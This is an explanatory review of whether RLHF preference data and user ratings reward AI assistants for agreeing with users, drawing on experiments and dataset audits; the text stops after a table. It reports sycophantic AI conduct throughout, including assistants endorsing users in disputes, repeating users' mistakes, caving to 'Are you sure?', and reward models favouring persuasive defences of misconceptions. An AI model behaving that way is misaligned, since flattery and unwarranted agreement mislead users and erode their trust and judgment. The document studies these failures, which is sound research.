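# Do user feedback and preference data select against disagreeing or pluralistic AI responses?

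## How do ratings and comparisons become a training signal?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which produce text a small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. Developers train these models in stages, and at least one stage usually depends on people's judgments of the models' answers. The judgments come from annotators, whom companies recruit to compare answers, and from users who click a thumbs-up or pick the better of two replies. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

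People like to hear they are right, so raters (anyone whose judgment of an answer the developer records) might score agreement above correction, or a confident one-sided answer above one that lays out several views. Training on their judgments could then remove disagreement and variety from the model's answers. Whether it does depends on how the developer turns those judgments into a training signal.

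### One prompt through the stages

Suppose a user wants to get rid of a cold by Friday and asks how to persuade a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. The user is mistaken, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. One possible answer agrees with the user's premise and supplies a persuasive script. Another corrects the premise by explaining that antibiotics will not help, and suggests what might ease the symptoms by Friday.

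Before a model can give either answer, its developer pre-trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 version) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base model names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. A base model might well continue the antibiotics request with three more posts in the style of a health forum.

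The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model to predict those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and judge outputs, and the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, a model replies to the antibiotics request as an assistant would, but it may give the script in one sample and the correction in the next.

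After fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and annotators say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A comparison shows only which of the available answers an annotator preferred, so if every answer goes along with a user's mistaken belief about antibiotics, the annotator has no correction to choose.

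Instructions to annotators also matter. When criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. An annotator following the training instructions could have picked the persuasive script in good faith.

### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can ask an annotator about every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to stand in. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

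P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the agreeing answer scores 1.2 and the correcting answer scores 0.8, the difference is 0.4. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the agreeing answer about 60% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation by adjusting the scores until the formula makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 out of 100 raters pick the agreeing answer, the best fit scores it higher than the other answer by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The formula also doesn't distinguish between 100 people who each waver and a population in which 60 firmly hold one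 view and 40 the other.

A reward model is useful because it also scores answers that no one has rated. Any feature that tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones across the dataset can raise the score, even if it is incidental. Lambert lists length, formatting and sycophancy among the known biases of preference data, and notes that sycophancy is harder to detect and remove than the other two.

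In the reinforcement learning stage the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the assistant towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

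maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the assistant can lose its earlier variety and produce only a few high-reward answers.

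The best solution to this problem makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If an assistant starts out giving the script and the correction equally often, and the script's reward is 0.4 higher, the script's share rises to 73% at β = 0.4 and to 98% at β = 0.1. Actual training only approximates these idealised end points, but they show that a 60:40 split among raters does not determine how often the finished model will agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove conditions under which this kind of optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs.

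Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of two common shortcuts, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the starting model. It gives more weight to pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalised objective, so a bias in the pairs can pass directly into the model.

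Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one, without changing the assistant's parameters. This can still change behaviour a good deal. If one answer in ten endorses the user's mistake, and the reward model always scores such answers highest, best-of-8 returns an endorsement 57% of the time. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected answers, which makes the selection permanent.

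The 2022 recipe has since grown. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, then on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems. Later recipes use far more computation on checkable tasks, and some developers train separate specialist models before combining their skills in one model. Lambert describes preference training as one part of a larger process, concerned mostly with style and preferences that are hard to quantify. How an assistant tells someone they are wrong falls largely within that part.

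### Who does the rating

"Human feedback" covers several sources, and they differ in who judges and in what that person has at stake.

| Source | Who judges | What the judgment is |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotation | Contractors or specialists working from written instructions | A choice or ranking among answers, often to someone else's prompt |
| Side-by-side votes | Users, inside a product or on a public site such as Arena | A choice between two answers to the user's own prompt |
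| Thumbs up or down | The users who bother to click | Approval or disapproval of a single answer |
| A/B tests | Users who each receive one of two model versions | Group averages of thumbs, votes and usage |
| AI judges | A language model applying principles or a checklist | A choice between answers, or a score |

The InstructGPT annotators had not written most of the prompts they judged, and had to infer what the customer wanted. They had no personal stake in the answer, whereas a user rating the same answer has just had a plan endorsed or spoiled. Paid annotators are not always this detached, however. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the annotator held the conversation and then chose between two replies. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether the prompt's writer and the rater should be different people, to avoid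 sycophancy. Separating them is harder in practice, because a long conversation cannot easily continue while it waits for someone else to rate it.

Annotators' labels reflect more than their own tastes. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should favour. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values at large.

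User feedback enters at two points, training and pre-launch testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a flattering update to its GPT-4o model that April, describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of rewards for responses that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Before launch, the company also runs A/B tests to compare versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests don't change a model's parameters, but they help decide which version the public gets, so a preference for agreement could influence that choice even if no thumbs ratings were used in training.

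AI judges have spread because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of the method, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but more biased. An AI judge biased towards agreement would therefore show that bias consistently, and collecting more of its judgments would not average it out.

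### When agreement is sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or pushback. A model that withheld agreement from a claim or feeling that deserves it would be a worse assistant.

On factual questions, sycophancy is easy to distinguish from genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers by whether they match the user's claim and whether the claim is true. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. If the user claims it is 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement, provided the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. Otherwise, the model might simply not know the answer. Telling the mistaken user 6 is correct disagreement, and telling the correct user 5 is incorrect disagreement. Praise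 is separate, since "you are brilliant" can accompany any of the four. In the models they examined, Vennemeyer and colleagues could increase or decrease praise by altering internal activations while leaving agreement nearly unchanged, so training that reduces one need not affect the other.

Most conversations, such as those about a quarrel with a sister or a plan to quit a job, have no single correct answer against which to check a response. For these cases, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that must all hold for a response to be sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the response must move towards that cue; and the movement must make the response epistemically worse, for example by leaving a premise unexamined, omitting a needed caveat or leaving out relevant alternatives. Warmth and empathy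 alone are not sycophantic. By this test, an answer to the antibiotics request may sympathise at length about being ill before Friday, so long as it says that antibiotics will not help. The persuasive script is sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true, because it builds on the false premise.

The third condition requires judgment, and specialists disagree about it. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a study by Ye and colleagues in which 94.3% of experts agreed that AI sycophancy is a problem, but their ratings of individual cases had an intraclass correlation of only 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers also measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, endorsement of users' conduct in personal conflicts, support for their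 political views, and failure to question how they frame a request for advice. A finding about one of these may not apply to the others.

Disagreement is principled when the facts or the user's interests justify it, but a model that resists everything will also score well on a test where the user is always wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show how misleading such a test can be. They gave models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that contradicted the model's answer and was right in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when the same claim came from a source described as reliable, the figures were only slightly higher for Opus 5, at 27%, and 98% for Sonnet 5. Much of Opus 5's apparent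 independence was therefore reluctance to change its answer for anyone. They also argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Many questions have no settled answer, so the user has made no error for the model to correct. On these questions, the worry is that training narrows the range of answers the model will offer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates correct answers, which evidence can settle or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive evidence or substantial support. It then defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a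 city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic answer sets out all the reasonable positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. This is the kind of pluralism that a single rater can see and score, and it is what "pluralistic response" means unless otherwise specified. Its weakness is that somebody must decide which views are reasonable. Including unreasonable views creates false balance, such as an answer that gives "both sides" on whether antibiotics cure colds.

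Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. The risk is that the model may caricature the group whose perspective the user names.

Distributional pluralism concerns a model's answers taken together. If half of a population wants broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions. Any single reply may be entirely one-sided. The developer has to choose which population to match, and a good overall match can hide large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally sized groups, with 80% of one and 20% of the other favouring an option. A model that swaps the two groups still reproduces the overall figure of 50%.

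Training can increase Overton pluralism while reducing distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues say RLHF may encourage Overton pluralism to the extent that users like balanced answers, but they also report evidence that standard alignment reduces distributional pluralism. For example, an assistant could learn to present three views of car-free streets in every reply while giving nearly the same reply every time.

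### The claim in parts

The suspicion that human feedback selects against disagreement depends on several claims, any of which could be false. First, raters would have to favour agreement even when it is unwarranted. A preference for kind wording, or for agreement that happens to be correct, would do no damage, so the best experiment would show people answers that differ in little except whether they correct the user. Second, the reward model would have to learn the preference for unwarranted agreement, even though the more accurate answer wins many comparisons in the same dataset. This would produce a reward tilt, meaning a higher average reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief than for answers that correct it. Third, training would have to turn the tilt into behaviour, despite other rewards and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Finally, attributing the behaviour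 to feedback would require showing that it was not already present after pre-training or fine-tuning on example answers.

Whether training selects against pluralistic answers has to be tested separately from whether it rewards flattery. Raters who dislike flattery might still give a lower rating to an answer that presents three views when they wanted one. Even with no flattery in the data, a minority's preferences could be lost because the reward model gives each answer a single score for all users.

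## Do people rate agreeing answers more highly in experiments?

When people discuss their own conduct or opinions with an assistant, they usually give better ratings to one that takes their side. The main exceptions are factual questions, where users want their own guess checked, and assistants that combine agreement with heavy praise.

### Siding with the user in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments compared replies that approved of a user's behaviour with replies that condemned it. Two of the experiments used four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. In one dispute, a woman falls out with her sister, who had asked the woman's 16-year-old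 daughter to cook dinner. Reddit users had decided that the storyteller was in the wrong in all four disputes, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the storyteller. Participants imagined being the storyteller, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

In the third experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions, included in the preprint, to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions also required it to stay polite, respectful and empathic.

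The table shows how much approval changed each outcome compared with condemnation. The figures are regression estimates in points on a 1 to 7 scale (0 to 7 for trust), and none of their 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

| Outcome | Written disputes, tone varied (804 people) | Written disputes, human or AI label varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
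| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval changed participants' views of themselves more than their views of the assistant. In the first experiment, it added two points to people's belief that they were right, but only about two-thirds of a point to their rating of the reply. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. A developer who collected only quality ratings would see a mild preference for approving replies and miss the larger effect on users.

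Some of the higher ratings for the agreeing assistant may have been deserved. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues sought ambiguous conflicts in which either side could make a reasonable case, so the condemning assistant must sometimes have been unfair. Users may have rated it lower for that reason, and not because they preferred flattery. The written disputes are better evidence of whether people reward flattery, because Reddit voters had independently judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, though their judgment reflects the norms of a particular community.

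The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Comparing only the two extremes doesn't show how much of the difference comes from liking approval and how much from disliking condemnation.

### Where the ordinary assistant falls

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. In it, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third, included for comparison, was a popular model with no special instructions.

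People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. People liked and enjoyed the ordinary model about as much as the validating one, and put in about as much mental effort. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and points out that Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone later made a better decision.

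Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern for policy opinions. They had 200 people talk with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, point out weak reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. They instructed a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline version no such instructions.

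On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these, though with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Participants reported a drop in confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. That could help explain the lower ratings, but the overall test for differences in confidence loss fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

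The ratings bore little relation to how well each version resisted pressure to give wrong answers. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended with 82% correct, the baseline with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. Participants never saw these failures because they were discussing questions with no agreed answer, so Naveed and Fain do not conclude that people knowingly prefer errors. They also cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI.

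The less popular assistant did not clearly produce better work either. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the final emails scored much the same in every group. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), a reprint of a University of Michigan article, reports that people also turn against chatbots that contradict them on social issues.

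Ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal, which is probably one reason they rate about as well as sycophantic ones. Without special instructions, the model in Naveed and Fain's tests matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Cheng and colleagues concluded that 11 earlier models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than human advisers did.

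That figure is a difference in percentage points. According to counts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, human advisers answering general advice questions endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models did so in 77% to 94% of theirs. Their average of 87% was 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%. The Decoder correctly described the models as 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

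These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up more than half of the replies from every model and from the human advisers. Across all replies, humans explicitly endorsed the user about 12% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and GPT-5 39%, while two smaller models did so slightly less often than humans. Most of the models still leaned towards the user, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how replies with no clear position are counted.

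### When agreement costs trust

Users welcome agreement less when they have asked for a fact. In an early experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon Bonaparte died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version that agreed with whatever they guessed. Everyone had to consult the assistant on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people given the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeing version.

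Carro showed half of each group the correct answers, to find out whether people distrusted agreement itself or only the mistakes it led to. In the agreeing group, 16 people followed the assistant throughout without seeing the correct answers. Of these, 15 said that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. On a trust questionnaire, however, only the people who had seen the correct answers showed a significant loss of trust.

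The agreement in this experiment was also cruder than a commercial assistant's. Carro calls it highly exaggerated, and rejected 70 further participants because they had not followed instructions or because the custom model had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Even so, the difference from the results on quarrels makes sense. Few people mind being wrong about Napoleon, and someone checking a guess with an assistant gains nothing from hearing it repeated. Someone describing a row with a sister has a self-image to protect and can't look up who was right.

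Agreement can also seem less authentic when it comes with praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adopted their view or kept presenting pros and cons. Each version was either complimentary or neutral in tone. When the tone was complimentary, people rated the agreeing version as less authentic than the balanced one (3.55 versus 4.03 on a seven-point scale). When the tone was neutral, they rated it as more authentic (4.09 versus 3.71). In a statistical model linking these effects, higher perceived authenticity was associated with greater trust.

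The effect was small, however, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity that other factors left unexplained. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. If the pattern holds more widely, raters who penalise only the gushing could teach a model to drop the praise and keep the agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues were able to adjust these two behaviours separately inside models.

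People can recognise sycophancy when a chatbot displays enough of it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on a sycophancy measure, a very large difference. They noticed uncritical agreement and fawning much more than excitement. This does not mean they objected to it, and participants in the conflict experiments may often have missed it. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write down their impressions, 7% of those with the approving assistant and 8% of those with the condemning one described it as objective or unbiased, a difference that was not significant.

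### Why might agreement earn a better rating?

People may find agreeing answers better argued because they look harder for flaws in answers that contradict them. The comments about objectivity fit this explanation, since some participants took approval to be a fair assessment. Cheng and colleagues also found, in the written disputes where they varied the label, that approval had a stronger effect on people's belief that they were right when they saw the adviser as more objective.

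Disagreement also threatens face, the self-image that a person wants others to respect. Sun and Wang measured a related response, psychological reactance, which is the resistance people feel when someone seems to push them towards a view. They asked participants about irritation and anger, and whether they had noticed themselves looking for flaws. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the agreeing version and 2.75 with the balanced one, even though the balanced version did not openly oppose the user. The objective assistant in Naveed and Fain's study did worst on respect, which also suggests people felt slighted.

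A third possible explanation is that people mistake warmth for quality. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Sun and Wang found that a complimentary tone gave people a stronger sense that someone was present, which was associated with higher trust.

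However, warmth does not explain the preference for approval in the written disputes. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content. Approval raised rated quality, trust and the wish to return, but the friendly voice had no significant overall effect on any of them after correction for multiple tests. In the only significant interaction between the two, approval increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. Sun and Wang similarly found that praise made agreement less convincing.

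None of the experiments above made the comparison needed to tell whether people mark down corrections because arguments seem better when they agree with them or because they want to save face. Researchers could test this by showing the same correction to people who had made the claim themselves and to people who held the same view but saw the answer addressed to a stranger. If agreement makes arguments seem better, both groups should mark the correction down. If people want to save face, those being corrected should mark it down more.

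A neutral assistant would help researchers distinguish liking approval from disliking being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, under the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic assistant. Researchers can therefore be more confident that a difference between the two comes from active affirmation, though some users may still hear neutrality as approval.

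### From one rating to a pairwise label

Participants in the rating experiments each rated one assistant, whereas annotators usually choose between answers. The ratings from Cheng and colleagues' live chats can be roughly converted into such choices. Their confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the 0.46-point advantage for approval is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the approving assistant would be higher than a random rating of the condemning one about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.37.

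People choosing directly between the two answers could favour the approving one more or less often than that. Some people score everything generously and others harshly. Having the same person judge both answers removes this variation, which would make the preference for approval easier to detect. But reading the critical answer could also show people what the approving one had left out. In the live chats, the approving assistant raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to Cheng and colleagues, so users who saw only that assistant had little to remind them that the perspective was missing.

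Participants judging the written disputes were closer than those in the live chats to the position of an annotator judging someone else's prompt, because they had not lived through the quarrels. They still preferred approval, but they had been told to imagine themselves as the storyteller. An annotator who is told to check facts and has no reason to take the user's side might choose differently.

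The answers in these experiments also differed much more than most pairs from a single model would. An annotator rarely has to choose between total approval and total condemnation. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that ratings may not rise steadily with agreement, since they fell when the assistant was more challenging than the baseline but did not detectably rise when it was more sycophantic. A reward model trained on similar judgments might learn to penalise challenge without learning to reward extra flattery.

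Participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, before they had apologised to anyone or acted on the advice (later sections cover delayed ratings). The experiments measured only whether participants said they would return. Annotators choose immediately too, so the experiments resemble ordinary preference data in that respect. But the answers annotators compare also differ in accuracy, detail and length, and any of these could outweigh a preference for agreement.

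## Do preference datasets reward agreement?

In most of the comparisons researchers have audited, the answer raters chose was no more agreeable than the one they rejected. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two large datasets and about 52% in a third. Much of this agreement was warranted, because users are often right. But in votes from one public chatbot site, some of the strongest preference for agreement appeared when the user had got something wrong.

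### The first audit

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence. It first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all deferred to users. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

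All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies. They took 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

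Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply with only this advantage would be preferred at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also helped. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with some of the data or features left out, belief-matching remained among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

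The belief feature was also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 labeled which reply agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated or implied. Someone who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference, and a reply that respects it is just doing what the user asked. The feature also covered agreement with correct beliefs. The regression controlled for truthfulness, but only crudely, using GPT-4's label for which reply, if either, was more truthful.

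Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on HH-RLHF and partly on AI judgments of harmlessness. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier assistant (best-of-N sampling). They then repeated the test with a short exchange added before the conversation, in which the user asked for the truth regardless of their own opinions. The preference model consistently selected more sycophantic answers without this exchange than with it. Even without the exchange, selection made the earlier assistant less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to repeat a mistake about a poem, than no selection did.

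As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this preference model with reinforcement learning, the assistant's feedback on arguments came to depend more on what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. The assistant was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly penalised it.

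### Persuasive errors against corrections

The same paper also tested whether raters prefer agreement with a mistaken belief to a correction. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. For each, they prepared one paragraph defending it and another explaining why it was wrong. To make the defences persuasive, they instructed a model to deceive people subtly and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

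The Claude 2 preference model scored a response defending the misconception above a bare "I don't think that's right" for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored an explained correction above the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of responses. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

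These crowdworkers didn't hold the beliefs themselves. They were asked only which response was better and told not to check facts elsewhere. When they chose the wrong paragraph, it was probably because it misled them, not because it agreed with them, so the result is better evidence of the limits of non-expert judgment than of a preference for agreement. The hardest group also contains some statements that are not plainly false, such as that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing" and that modern diets are worse because of junk food. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true.

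In a final test, the Claude 2 preference model chose from 4,096 answers written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. It picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when one existed would have picked a sycophantic one for about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the preference model ranked a sycophantic one higher.

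### Personal advice

Requests for personal advice, unlike questions about misconceptions, usually have no right answer, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, measured how far an answer protects the user's face, or self-image. They found 1,404 such requests in three preference datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 in UltraFeedback, which relies on AI feedback. GPT-4o then labelled the preferred and rejected answers.

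Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions instead of clear instructions. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to recommend coping with a situation rather than changing it. One user in the wider study wanted to become more fearless after several bad falls and nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. An answer that accepts this framing gives tips for becoming fearless, while one that challenges it points out that fear is a sensible response to traffic.

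Raters favoured two features of a response's wording, but the two features that concern the substance of its advice made no difference. Since warmth alone is not sycophantic, this result gives little support to the idea that preference data reward bad advice. It doesn't rule the idea out, because 1,404 requests might be too few to reveal a small preference for responses that accept the user's framing.

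The version published the following year, *ELEPHANT* (2026), also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, its term for protecting the user's face excessively. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), *ELEPHANT* analyzes four datasets, and the differences between preferred and rejected answers are statistically significant but small.

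### Checking whether the user was right

Neither audit separated users who deserved agreement from users who did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an AI grader to do this. It first identifies the claims a user makes and judges how well evidence supports each one. It labels the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as invalid, that turmeric cures arthritis as unsupported, and that remote work is more productive as contested. Reports about the user's own life, such as their boss yelling at them today, are labeled unverifiable, and claims based on faith or values have a separate label.

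The grader then rates each answer's agreeableness from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The steps in between are softer challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation. Finally, it combines the two judgments. An answer that fails to challenge a claim in need of correction counts as inappropriate agreement, as with the persuasive script for obtaining antibiotics. An answer that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

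The grader matched the majority verdict of three team members on 92% of 299 answers. On 99 further examples, it matched labels agreed by five experts 93% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers kept the 41,783 examples in which the user had made at least one claim, and split each four-way choice into pairs. Their main measure, the agreement margin, is how often the preferred answer is the more agreeable one minus how often it is the less agreeable one. The last column below is calculated from their figures, excluding ties.

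| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Agreement margin | Choice of the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

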